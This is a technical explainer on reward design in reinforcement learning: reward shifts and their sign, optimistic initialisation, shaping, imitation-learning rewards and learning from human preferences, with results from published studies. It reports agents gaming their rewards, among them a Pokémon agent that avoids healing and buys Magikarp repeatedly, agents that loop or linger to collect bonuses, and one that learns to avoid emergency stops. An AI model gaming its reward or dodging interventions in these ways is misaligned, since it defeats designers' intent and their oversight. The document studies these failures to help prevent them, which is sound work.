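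At a Pokémon Center, the player can also use a computer to put Pokémon into storage. When the agent happened to do this, its party's total level dropped sharply and it lost a large amount of reward. If a party had levels of 12, 8 and 6, for example, storing the last two would have lowered the total by 14. From then on the agent avoided Pokémon Centers, and so stopped healing its party, until Whidden adjusted the reward. He had not intended to penalise anything, but he had measured progress by the total level, so the agent lost reward when that total fell.

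A reward for changes in a total works much like a reward based on a potential. Without discounting, the penalty for storing a Pokémon and the reward for taking it out again cancel, just as the rewards and penalties cancel when a bicycle agent penalised for moving away from its goal rides in a circle. But the agent experiences the loss first, and if it then avoids the building, it never learns that it can recover the levels.

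If the reward had simply ignored drops in the total, the agent could have stored and withdrawn the same Pokémon repeatedly, earning a bonus for its levels each time. Rewarding the agent only for exceeding its highest total so far in the episode would avoid both problems, since storing a Pokémon would bring no penalty and withdrawing it would bring no bonus. But this would not have stopped the agent from buying Magikarp, an overpriced and nearly useless Pokémon that a salesman offers near Mt. Moon, because the purchase immediately adds five levels to the party. GamesRadar reports that the agent bought it more than 10,000 times over the course of training.

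## Does the sign matter when the best policy stays the same?

A learning agent starts with estimates of value, usually at or near zero, that determine what it tries first. An estimate of zero is optimistic if rewards are negative and pessimistic if they are positive, so the sign can affect training even when the best policy stays the same.

Suppose an agent can pull one of three levers, which give rewards of 1, 5 and 10. Each episode is a single pull, so adding a constant to every reward can't change which lever is best. The agent starts with an estimate of 0 for each lever, always pulls the lever with the highest estimate, and replaces that estimate with the reward it receives. After one pull of the first lever, its estimates are 1, 0 and 0, so it pulls the first lever forever.

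If the designer subtracts 11 from every reward, the levers give −10, −6 and −1. The first pull now leaves estimates of −10, 0 and 0, so the agent moves on to the second lever and then the third. Its estimates are then −10, −6 and −1, so it settles on the third lever, which is the best.

Researchers call starting estimates "optimistic initial values" when they are too high. If no reward is above zero, no true value can be above zero, so a table of zeros is optimistic. Each penalty lowers the estimate for the action just taken, and the agent moves on to one it hasn't tried. If rewards are positive, the same table is pessimistic, and the agent repeats the first action that produced a reward. Most programs also take occasional random actions, which would eventually lead the first agent to the third lever. Random actions help much less when a reward depends on many correct choices in a row.

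### Why a reward shift acts like a change in starting values

In Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. After taking the action, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The expression in brackets is the error in the old estimate.

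Suppose a second agent does the same continuing task with c added to every reward. Let k = c/(1 − γ), the amount by which the shift raises every true value, and write the second agent's estimates as Q + k. Its error is then

r + c + γ(max Q(s′, a′) + k) − (Q(s, a) + k) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) + c − (1 − γ)k

The last two terms cancel, because (1 − γ)k = c. Both agents therefore make the same corrections, and adding k to every estimate doesn't change which action looks best. If the second agent's estimates start at zero, it behaves exactly like an agent with the original rewards whose estimates start at −c/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, shifting every reward by −1 has the same effect as starting every estimate at 100, and shifting by +1 has the same effect as starting at −100.

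If the original rewards lie between 0 and 1, no true value can exceed 100, so a shift of −1 is just enough to guarantee optimism. Too much optimism wastes time. If a state's only action gives no reward and leads back to the same state, an agent with a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting estimate of 100 has to take that action about 690 times before the estimate falls to 50.

The equivalence is exact only if the task never ends. In an episodic task, the shift also adds a reward of −c/(1 − γ) for ending the episode, as an earlier section showed. If the only reward is for reaching the goal and nothing else ends the episode, a negative c makes that reward larger, so the best policy stays the same. A positive c penalises finishing and can make it best never to reach the goal.

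### How many steps to the first success?

If an agent is rewarded for reaching the goal, pays no penalty per step and starts with value estimates of zero, it learns nothing until it first reaches the goal. Until then, every estimate stays at zero, so the agent chooses at random. Suppose the goal is N moves away, and in each state one action leads forward while the other leads back to the start. The agent has to choose correctly N times in a row, which takes 2^(N+1) − 2 steps on average.

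The agent can't wander for so long when it receives −1 per step. With a learning rate of 1 and no discounting, each step lowers the total of the estimates by 1, apart from the difference between the estimates for the state the agent left and the state it reached. These differences largely cancel over a whole search. But no estimate can fall below its true value, which is minus the number of moves to the goal, so the agent can take only a limited number of steps before it must reach the goal. In this example, the limit is 1.5N(N + 1) + N steps.

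| Moves to the goal | Goal reward, average steps | Step penalty, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62 | 50 |
| 10 | 2,046 | 175 |
| 20 | 2.1 million | 650 |
| 30 | 2.1 billion | 1,425 |

Koenig and Simmons (1996) showed in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that this contrast holds in general. Earlier researchers had concluded that a learner without prior knowledge could need exponentially many steps to find a goal unless its learning method was extended. Koenig and Simmons proved that penalising each action, or changing the initial values, is enough to avoid this.

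*Exploration with and without a Map*, a 1993 workshop paper by Koenig and Simmons, had already shown that Q-learning with a reward of −1 per step and initial values of zero reaches the goal in a number of steps that grows no faster than n³, where n is the number of states. The bound follows from the same argument, since each state has at most about n actions and each action's true value is no lower than about −n. It assumes that actions have predictable effects, that the agent can always tell which state it is in, and that it can get from any state to any other.

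No search method that starts without knowledge can improve on n³ in every task. Koenig and Simmons describe a layout in which an unlucky agent tries every action that leads backwards before the one that leads forwards. Any method can then need at least (n³ − n)/6 steps, or 20,825 for 50 states. On some other layouts, an agent that remembers a map does far better. In one with 101 states, Q-learning can need at least 62,475 steps, while a version that follows the shortest known path on its map to the next untried action needs at most 3,974.

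### Reward shifts with neural networks

When values are stored in a table, an action keeps its starting value until the agent tries it. In a neural network, that value can change sooner, because each update also changes the estimates for other states. In *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) assumed that the estimates for very unfamiliar actions would stay near zero, and tested whether reward shifts still had the expected effect.

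The first experiment used Q-learning in a maze that gave +1 at the far corner and nothing elsewhere. Shifting the rewards down made the agent find the goal much sooner, and it learned faster than an agent given a bonus for rarely visited states. An agent must visit a new state before it can receive such a bonus, whereas optimistic values make the state attractive beforehand.

Sun and colleagues then tested DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network, on a task with a car in a valley and four small navigation tasks. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward improved exploration. They also tried Random Network Distillation, a popular method that gives a larger bonus in less familiar states. At the start of training, every state is unfamiliar and the bonus is about 1 everywhere, so it acts as a positive shift. DQN did worse with this bonus than without it. Once they subtracted a constant that kept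 the bonus below zero, the method helped.

A positive shift can help when an agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded experience. If the agent overestimates an action missing from the records, it can't try the action and discover the mistake, so pessimism about untried actions is safer. Sun and colleagues found that positive shifts improved two standard methods on simulated robots, and negative shifts made them worse. They added 8 to every reward in most of these tests, which is equivalent to lowering the starting values by 800 at γ = 0.99. The best shift varied by task. For one of the methods, a shift of 50 improved results further on a walking task, while a shift of 1 worked better than 8 on a hopping task.

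These robot results have another possible explanation. In the usual hopping and walking tasks, a fall ends the episode, so 8 extra points per step also act as a survival bonus. If the program sets the value after a fall to zero, the shift adds a penalty of 800 for falling. The experiments can't separate this effect from pessimism about untried actions.

Sun and colleagues also combined shifts in ordinary training with TD3, an algorithm for continuous control in which a policy network learns to choose actions that a value network scores highly. They trained three value networks on the same experience, with shifts of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, and picked one at random to guide the policy. This did better than standard TD3 in all five tasks. They acknowledge that there is no theory yet for choosing the constant.

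In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), Nguyen, Le and colleagues tried to choose the constant automatically. Their agent adjusted a genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly alters and recombines candidate solutions. The algorithm searched for a hidden string of zeros and ones, using only the number of correct positions in each guess, and the agent chose how many new candidates to generate at each stage. Mathematicians have derived a very good rule for this choice, so Nguyen and colleagues could compare the agent's policy with it.

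A variant of DQN explored too little, especially on longer strings. A shift calculated from reward statistics corrected this without separate tuning for each string length. The agent then performed about as well as the mathematical rule and needed orders of magnitude less experience than an earlier automatic method. PPO failed to find good policies even after extensive tuning.

The variant of DQN also learned better without discounting. With γ = 1, the expression −c/(1 − γ) has no finite value, and the total shift grows with the length of the episode. The shift may therefore have changed the task as well as the exploration, so the test is better evidence that shifting helps in practice than that the equivalence explains why.

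A shift also has to apply to every reward the agent learns from. Vargas, Andjelic and Barati Farimani (2020), in *Effects of Sparse Rewards of Different Magnitudes in the Speed of Learning*, trained a simulated arm to slide an object to a target, with a reward of −1 off the target and 0 on it. An extra −1 on random steps improved learning, while an extra +1 made it worse. But about 80 per cent of the training examples were failures that the program had relabelled as successes, by pretending the target was wherever the object had ended up. These kept a reward of 0, so with an extra +1 on every step, a real miss earned the same reward as a relabelled success. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the sign itself.

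### Choosing a constant for a potential

The same equivalence holds for potential-based shaping, which adds a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each step and leaves the best policy unchanged. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent with this bonus learns exactly like an agent without it whose starting estimates are higher by Φ(s) in each state. The error in the shaped agent's estimate is

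r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

= r + γ max[Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

The second line is the error of an unshaped agent whose value estimates are Q + Φ. The two agents therefore make the same corrections at every step if they have the same experience.

They also choose actions the same way if their choices depend only on the differences between estimates within a state, because Φ(s) adds the same amount to every action's estimate in that state. Wiewiora points out that nearly all common rules have this property, including taking the best-looking action with occasional random moves. When an agent stores its estimates in a table, a designer can skip the shaping and put the potential into the table's starting values. Setting the starting values precisely is harder with a neural network, so shaping may still be simpler.

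Because a potential changes the starting values, even a perfect one can slow learning. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) tested the optimal values as a potential on a 25-by-25 grid. This made the shaped reward zero for every optimal move and negative for every other move.

Agents whose estimates started at 1 had to try every action, often more than once. Those that started at −1 tended to stick with whichever poor action they had tried first, because its estimate rose towards zero. Neither group settled on a good policy within 100,000 training steps. Agents that started at zero improved quickly but took much longer to become steady, because an untried action looked as good as an optimal one. A slightly pessimistic starting value of −0.01 solved this problem.

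Müller and Kudenko then worked out how to get the same benefit by adding a constant to the potential. Suppose every estimate starts at Q₀ and an ordinary step gives a reward of r₀. The agent's first update raises the estimate for an action only if

r₀ + bonus > (1 − γ)Q₀

Ideally, this should hold whenever the move increases the potential and fail otherwise. The remedy is to add b to every shaped reward, where

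b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r₀

The condition then becomes bonus > 0. To add b to each reward without changing the best policy, the designer subtracts b/(1 − γ) from the potential of every non-terminal state.

If the step penalty is 1, the starting estimates are zero and γ = 0.99, a good move with a bonus of 0.5 gives −1 + 0.5 = −0.5. The agent's estimate for that move falls, so it tries something else next time. Setting b = 1 adds 1 to the total, so the same move gives −1 + 0.5 + 1 = +0.5 and the agent repeats it. A bad move with a bonus of −0.5 still gives a negative total, −1 − 0.5 + 1 = −0.5, so the agent avoids it.

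The constant can cause trouble at the end of an episode. Terminal states must keep a potential of zero, but the constant lowers the potential of every other state by 100, so the move that ends an episode gives 100 extra, whether the agent has succeeded or failed. Policies are still ranked correctly by return, because the extra 1 on each ordinary step and the extra 100 on the last one add up to a discounted total of 100, however long the episode lasts. But an agent early in training may settle on the first ending it finds. Müller and Kudenko therefore consider the method less suitable for short episodes and for tasks where it matters how the episode ends.

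### A test in which sign hardly mattered

In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) reached a different conclusion about sign. They trained agents to protect a simulated computer network from an attacker that tries to take over one machine after another. Every episode lasts exactly 100 steps, so a reward shift can't change the best policy.

An agent that received +1 whenever no machine was compromised usually defended the network well, while one that received −1 only when every machine was compromised usually did badly. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sign, because the rewards also differ in other ways. As the second agent improves, it loses every machine less often, so it has less and less to learn from.

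To isolate the effect of the sign, Bates and colleagues took two rewards and shifted each one across zero. They trained 25 PPO agents with each version on a network of ten machines. The table gives the average number of compromised machines per step when the defender could only scan the network or restore a machine. Lower is better.

| Reward | Attacker moves first | Defender moves first | Random order |
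|---|---|---|---|
| +1 if no machine is compromised, otherwise 0 | 0.90 | 3.91 | 1.35 |
| The same, shifted by −1 | 0.90 | 2.61 | 1.35 |
| −1 for each compromised machine | 1.57 | 1.76 | 6.85 |
| The same, shifted by +10 | 1.49 | 1.25 | 6.43 |

Changing the sign made little difference in the first and third columns. In the second, the negative version did better for the first reward, and the positive version did better for the other. What the agent was rewarded for usually mattered more than the sign.

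Bates and colleagues then tested a wider range of shifts and at first found that the constant had a significant effect. They traced the drops in performance to how a widely used version of PPO limits its updates. PPO trains a policy and a value estimate together. To prevent sudden jumps, this version caps the combined size of the two updates and shrinks both in proportion if they exceed the cap.

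Suppose the cap is 0.5, the policy's update has a size of 0.3 and the value estimate's update has a size of 0.4. Their combined size is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, so the program applies both in full. If a shift has made the value estimate badly wrong, its update might instead have a size of 4, which makes the combined size about 4.01. The program then shrinks both updates to about an eighth of their size, so the policy hardly changes even though nothing was wrong with its own update.

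The researchers gave the policy and the value estimate separate networks with separate caps, adjusted some other settings and repeated the test. When the defender had only the two basic actions, all five shifts now gave nearly identical results. The next table shows the hardest case, in which the order of moves was random and the defender could also place decoys. The third column compares the average sizes of the two updates late in training.

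| Shift | Value of a fully compromised network (γ = 0.92) | Value update ÷ policy update | Compromised machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 6.25 | 7.7 | 2.02 |
| 0 | 0 | 4.3 | 2.69 |
| −0.5 | −6.25 | 5.7 | 2.40 |
| −1 | −12.5 | 9.7 | 2.67 |
| −1.5 | −18.75 | 14.4 | 4.98 |

The relative size of the value update is smallest with no shift and grows as the shift moves in either direction, which suggests that distance from zero matters more than sign. The largest shift still gave the worst defence in this case. The explanation is plausible, but Bates and colleagues changed several things at once and give no scores for the runs that first showed the problem. In the earlier comparison, a shift of −1 did no clear harm even with the standard program.

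### How a baseline cancels the shift

PPO responds differently from Q-learning because it is a policy-gradient method. These methods store the probability of each action and adjust it after seeing how well the action turned out, rather than choosing the action with the highest estimate. In the simplest version, the agent makes an action more likely in proportion to the return that followed, so without any correction, these methods are sensitive to sign too.

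Suppose an agent chooses with equal probability between a good action, which earns a reward of 1, and a bad one, which earns −1. After each attempt, the method updates the agent's preference for the good action, adding half the reward if the agent tried the good action and subtracting half the reward if it tried the bad one.

| Shift | Change after trying the good action | Change after trying the bad action | Average change |
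|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| +100 | +50.5 | −49.5 | +0.5 |
| −100 | −49.5 | +50.5 | +0.5 |

The average change is the same in every row, but individual changes are about 100 times as large after a shift, and half of them are in the wrong direction. As with the three levers, a positive shift makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever it has just tried, and a negative shift makes it more likely to try the alternative.

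The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, which is normally the estimated value of the state. The difference between an action's value and the state's value is the action's advantage:

advantage = Q(s, a) − V(s)

In a continuing task, a shift of c adds c/(1 − γ) to both terms, so it cancels. In the example, a baseline of 100 turns rewards of 101 and 99 back into 1 and −1. But the agent has to learn the baseline, and the value estimate also starts near zero, so part of the shift remains in the advantages until the estimate has adjusted to it. The baseline therefore moves most of the problem from the policy to the value estimate, which is where Bates and colleagues found it.

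Differences in how the algorithms explore explain much of the disagreement between the results. Q-learning, DQN and TD3 use value estimates to decide which actions to favour, so shifting the rewards changes what they explore. PPO explores through the randomness in its policy and learns from advantages, so a shift affects it mainly by changing the size of the errors in its value estimate. Bates and colleagues trained DQN agents on their main rewards but tested the shifts only with PPO.

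The tasks also differ in how hard it is to find a reward. In the maze, an agent may wander for a long time before it learns anything. In the cyber-defence task, each episode starts with an uncompromised network, which is the state the agent has to preserve. Bates and colleagues give this as one reason why a simple reward worked so well there. Optimism about untried actions is less useful when the agent starts at the goal.

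### Subtracting the average reward

A very large shift can harm value-based methods, whether it is positive or negative. Wan and colleagues added 100 to every reward in their continuing tasks, trained four algorithms, and subtracted the 100 before measuring performance. The table shows the percentage change in the agents' advantage over random behaviour in five tasks with simulated robots. A change of −100 per cent means the agent did no better than random.

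| Task | DDPG | TD3 | Soft Actor-Critic | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −93% | −96% | −55% | −70% |
| Ant | −137% | −126% | −85% | −63% |
| Hopper | −54% | −70% | −21% | −28% |
| Humanoid | −106% | −132% | −114% | −46% |
| Walker2d | −50% | −69% | −44% | −44% |

Subtracting 100 from every reward gave similar results. If optimism and pessimism were the main cause, the two shifts should have had different effects. PPO lost less than DDPG and TD3 on all five tasks, as expected from its use of advantages, but it still lost a lot.

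Wan and colleagues explain the damage by splitting the value of a state into two parts. One part is the policy's average reward per step divided by 1 − γ, which is the same in every state. The other part is how much better or worse the state is than the rest, and only this part helps the agent choose. At γ = 0.99, adding 100 to every reward adds 10,000 to the common part. An error of 0.1% in the network's estimate is then about 10, which can easily hide the difference between a good action and a bad one.

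Reward centering, a method that Naik and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes most of the common part by subtracting an estimate of the average reward, R̄, from each reward. The version that Wan and colleagues favour learns this estimate from the same error that it uses to update the values:

error = r − R̄ + γV(s′) − V(s)

R̄ ← R̄ + step size × error

If rewards are consistently higher than the agent predicts, the errors are positive and R̄ rises. R̄ can then absorb an offset that the network would otherwise have to learn separately for every state. A simple running average of past rewards also helped in tests, but it is theoretically unsound for algorithms that learn from old experience, because the average partly reflects policies the agent no longer follows.

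Centering removed all the harm from adding 100. It also helped without the artificial shift, with average improvements across 15 tasks of 51 per cent for DDPG, 22 per cent for TD3, 158 per cent for Soft Actor-Critic and 9 per cent for PPO. Almost all of the Soft Actor-Critic improvement comes from one swimming task, and without that task the average is about 7 per cent. Centering only partly solved the problems that Wan and colleagues saw when they raised γ from 0.99 to 0.999.

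With centering, subtracting a constant from the rewards is unlikely to encourage exploration, because R̄ will gradually fall by the same amount and cancel the change. Centering is also unsafe in most episodic tasks because, like any other reward shift, it changes the incentive to end the episode. A robot that receives 6 per step for walking would receive about zero after centering, so it would lose almost no reward by falling.

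## What if the reward is learned from people instead of written by hand?

Many tasks are hard to describe with a hand-written reward, so designers often have a program learn one from people. The people may demonstrate the task, compare pairs of clips of the agent, or praise and scold it while it works. Whether an ordinary step then earns slightly more or slightly less than zero often depends on a formula that the designer chose for other reasons.

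### Imitating an expert

In adversarial imitation learning, an agent and a classifier train against each other. The classifier receives actions from an expert's demonstrations and from the agent, and estimates the probability, D, that each action came from the expert. The agent's reward rises with D, so the agent gets more reward when the classifier mistakes its actions for the expert's.

Two common formulas for this reward are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. A third formula adds the two and can take either sign. At D = 0.5, where the classifier can't tell the agent from the expert, the formulas give these totals (with natural logarithms and no discounting).

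| Reward | Per step | 10-step episode | 1,000-step episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.69 | 6.9 | 693 |
| log D | −0.69 | −6.9 | −693 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first formula therefore contains a hidden survival bonus and the second a hidden step penalty, whatever the expert did. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested the survival bonus on its own in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*. They fixed D at 0.5 for every action, so the agent could learn nothing about the expert, and trained the one-legged robot Hopper with −log(1 − D). The agent scored about 1,000, a third of the expert's score and more than an agent trained to copy the demonstrations directly. Hopper's standard reward includes a survival bonus of 1 per step, so a robot can score about 1,000 by standing still for a full episode.

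A trained classifier gives low scores to actions the expert never takes, but this doesn't remove the incentive to linger. Kostrikov and colleagues use an example in which the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, while the agent steps back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. The best possible classifier gives the backward step D = 0, the move from state 1 to state 2 D = 0.5, and the final move D = 2/3. If the reward is −log(1 − D), these moves earn 0, 0.69 and 1.10. At γ = 0.99, the direct route has a return of 1.78 and the detour 2.44, because the agent collects the reward for the first move twice and isn't penalised for going back. The direct route is better only if γ is below about 0.73.

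*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* derives a similar limit for an ideal classifier that gives a reward of 1 for every expert action and 0 for any other. An agent one step from finishing can take the last expert action and receive 1, or it can alternate forever between a wrong action and a right one for a discounted return of γ/(1 − γ²). That return is more than 1 whenever γ exceeds 0.618, and about 50 at γ = 0.99.

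With an ideal classifier, the mixed formula solves this problem because each wrong action loses as much reward as a right one gains. But real classifiers easily recognise an untrained agent. At D = 0.1, the mixed reward is −2.2, so the agent gains by ending the episode early. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that agents trained this way often do so.

### Learning a reward for the state after termination

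All three formulas leave the reward after termination at zero. Kostrikov and colleagues learn that reward too. They add an artificial end state to every episode that terminates, in both the demonstrations and the agent's attempts, and the classifier scores it like any other state. The end state gets a positive reward if the expert reaches it more often than the agent does. If only the agent's attempts end there, because the expert never falls, the reward is negative.

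The agent receives the end state's reward, r, on every step after termination, so the discounted total is γr/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, a reward of 0.1 adds up to 9.9. Kostrikov and colleagues found that training was much less stable when they added this total directly than when the algorithm learned the end state's value.

They tested the method on a simulated Kuka arm that had to reach one of three blocks as quickly as possible, or push one block next to another. People wearing virtual-reality headsets provided the demonstrations. With −log(1 − D) and no reward after termination, the agent failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations. The full method learned quickly, but its published version also uses the mixed formula, so the end state alone may not explain the improvement.

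### Several ways to end an episode

A single end state can't distinguish success from failure. The neutral-reward study tested this with five small grid tasks:

- **Empty:** the agent walks to a goal.
- **DoorKey:** the agent finds a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal.
- **GoToDoor:** opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success.
- **RedBlueDoors:** the agent should open a red door and then a blue one, but opening the blue door always ends the episode.
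- **DistShift:** the agent should reach a goal without touching lava, and either one ends the episode.

The agents learned from 1,000 demonstrations of about ten steps each. The table gives success rates over 60 attempts, 20 by each of three trained agents.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
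| log D, with D fixed at 0.5 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned reward after termination | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

With −log(1 − D), episodes ran to the time limit in every task. With log D, the reward is negative at every step, and this penalty was enough to solve Empty without any information from the expert. In GoToDoor, with the same penalty and D fixed, the agent went to the nearest door, which is sometimes the red one.

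The learned reward after termination did worst in GoToDoor, where its 26 per cent is close to the 25 per cent expected from opening doors at random. This fits the study's explanation that the agent collects the same end-state reward whichever door it opens. However, the study used its own version of Kostrikov and colleagues' method with a different learning algorithm, so the original might have done better. The mixed reward's advantage over log D is also small for a test with three agents per method.

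### Different results on walking robots

A larger comparison seems to contradict these results. Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, tested eight formulas on six simulated control tasks. The next table shows the results for four of the formulas, with PPO and five demonstrations per task. A score of 1 is roughly the expert's level.

| Task | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) | e^D |
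|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hopper | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| Walker2d | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| BipedalWalker | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Reacher | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

In HalfCheetah and Reacher, the agent can't end the episode early, and all four formulas worked. In the other tasks, a fall ends the episode, and the formulas that can go negative mostly failed. A hidden step penalty should have this effect on a robot that hasn't yet learned to stand. But the mixed formula did very well on BipedalWalker when Wang replaced PPO with TD3, so it doesn't always fail.

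Wang suggests that the bias towards lingering may be less widespread than people had thought. But the five MuJoCo tasks (all the tasks except BipedalWalker) never end in success, so they couldn't show whether an agent avoids finishing.

The results for e^D show that a positive reward can also be too high. With e^D, the agent receives at least 1 per step, even for actions nothing like the expert's, and at most 2.72. Wang thinks this guaranteed reward harms early learning. The reward D, which ranges from 0 to 1, matched −log(1 − D) on all six tasks.

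Researchers still choose the sign by hand. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) warns that positive learned rewards can stop a robot from completing manipulation tasks that end when it succeeds. As a remedy, the paper describes capping the learned reward and subtracting the cap from the reward at every step, so the reward stays negative.

The way a program records human interruptions can introduce the same bias. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) fine-tunes a policy so that an expert has to step in less often, while keeping it close to its original behaviour. When the program treated each emergency stop as a termination, the agent learned to put avoiding stops ahead of everything else, and its success rate collapsed. This happened even when a stop carried no penalty, because the agent lost all the reward it could have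 earned afterwards. The paper therefore treats a stop as a truncation.

### Comparing pairs of clips

People can also watch two short clips of an agent and choose the better one. A program then looks for a reward that explains their choices. The usual model assumes that only the total reward within each clip matters. If the totals are G_A and G_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(G_B − G_A))

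Suppose two three-step clips have total rewards of −1 and −3. The model predicts that a person will choose the first clip 88 per cent of the time. Adding 2 to every step raises the totals to 5 and 3, but the difference is still 2, so the prediction is still 88 per cent.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that comparisons between equally long clips can never reveal a constant added to the reward at every step. This constant is harmless if every episode has the same length, as when people compare single answers from a chatbot. If lengths vary, it can reverse the task, for example by turning a penalty of 1 per step into a bonus of 1.

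In practice, implementation details set the constant. Knox and colleagues list earlier projects that normalised the learned rewards, limited them to a fixed range or penalised large values, without discussing what this assumed about the task. For example, if a program shifts the rewards to average zero, above-average rewards become positive, and an agent that can keep earning them gains by never finishing. Many researchers instead make all episodes the same length, which Knox and colleagues suspect is partly a response to poor results when lengths vary.

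Their stopgap is to include clips in which the episode ends partway through and to fix the reward after termination at zero, so that people's choices provide evidence about the sign of the reward. Suppose clip A reaches the goal on its first step and then shows two steps of nothing, while clip B shows three steps of wandering. With a reward of −1 per step, the totals are −1 and −3, so the model predicts that people will choose A 88 per cent of the time. With +1 per step, the totals are 1 and 3, and the prediction falls to 12 per cent.

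With such clips, the usual model led to near-optimal policies in 91 of 100 random grid worlds after 3,000 simulated comparisons. Without them, it performed catastrophically with both simulated and real human preferences. The method still assumes that people place no value on the time after an episode. Someone who expects a robot to start another useful job when it finishes may value that time more.

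A designer who knows how a task ends can also set the sign directly. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) learned rewards for three simulated aircraft tasks as short lists of readable rules. Their method first gives each whole flight a score that fits the comparisons between flights, and the scores would fit equally well if a constant were added to all of them. For a landing task, which usually ends in success, they set the best flight's score to zero and made the rest negative, so that the agent wouldn't prolong the flight. For two tasks of fixed length, they used positive scores, mainly because they found these easier to read.

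With 1,000 simulated comparisons, the landing agent lost only about 5 per cent of the advantage that an agent trained on the true reward had over random behaviour. Bewley and colleagues didn't test the opposite sign. Their choice of sign also depends on how the task ends, since negative rewards could encourage the agent to crash early if crashes ended the episode too.

### Judging decisions instead of totals

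Knox and colleagues propose that people judge clips by regret, the expected return an agent gives up by not acting optimally, rather than by total reward. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, and one clip shows an agent taking two steps towards its goal while another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips total −2, so the usual model predicts an even split, but most people would presumably prefer the first. The first clip has a regret of 0, while the second has a regret of 4 because the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back.

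Regret can reveal the constant, because a shift that changes the best policy also changes which clips have low regret. If each step earned +1, for example, heading for the goal would be a mistake. Regret predicted 1,812 human choices in a grid-based delivery game better than total reward did, with an average prediction error (cross-entropy) of 0.573 against 0.620, where lower is better and guessing would give 0.693. However, the regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is less likely in an unfamiliar task.

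In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) then asked what happens if people judge by regret but the program assumes they judge by total reward. The program in effect learns each action's advantage under the optimal policy, which is zero for the best action and negative for every other. If the estimate is perfect, using it as the reward therefore preserves the best policies and gives the agent no reason to prolong or shorten an episode.

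A small error can upset this balance. Suppose the program learns a reward of +0.01 for each of four moves that bring the agent back to where it started. Without discounting, the agent can earn an unlimited total by repeating the loop forever, so it never finishes. If every such loop has a negative total, the agent must end the episode, even if the task is to keep going.

Knox and colleagues compared agents that used the learned values as a reward with agents that simply took the action with the highest learned value, a choice that doesn't change when a constant is added to every value. The two performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, and the sign of the best loop's total reward correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of those. Including clips that continue after termination moved the best action's learned value closer to zero in each state, but didn't remove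 the bias.

### Praise in real time

When people reward an agent live, the total reward tends to be positive. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, looked at 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or drive a car out of a valley. All but one gave more praise than punishment, and the exception gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game gave more praise than punishment.

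This creates what Knox and Stone call positive circuits, loops of behaviour that earn more praise than punishment each time round. Suppose a trainer's feedback averages +0.5 per step. At γ = 0.99, continuing forever is worth 50. An agent one step from the goal would need an extra 49.5 on top of the usual 0.5 to make finishing worth as much, but each press of the reward key counts as only 1.

Knox and Stone modelled the feedback of each of the 19 car trainers and used the models to train new agents with different discount factors (γ). With γ = 1, none of the 19 agents ever reached the goal within 400 steps, and with γ = 0.99, 18 of them never did. Knox and Stone watched five of the γ = 1 agents, and all five were going in circles. Under every model, the agent trained with γ = 1 received more reward per episode than the one trained with γ = 0, although it performed worse. However, the trainers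 had been teaching agents that considered only immediate reward, and they might have behaved differently with agents that planned ahead.

In a second experiment, 42 people recruited online each trained a simulated robot to cross a small grid. Each robot learned with the discount factor, γ, under test, so trainers could adapt their feedback to it. Success fell steadily as γ rose from 0 to 1. Some trainers tried to adapt, and one reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. Even so, 35 of the 42 sets of feedback contained at least one positive circuit.

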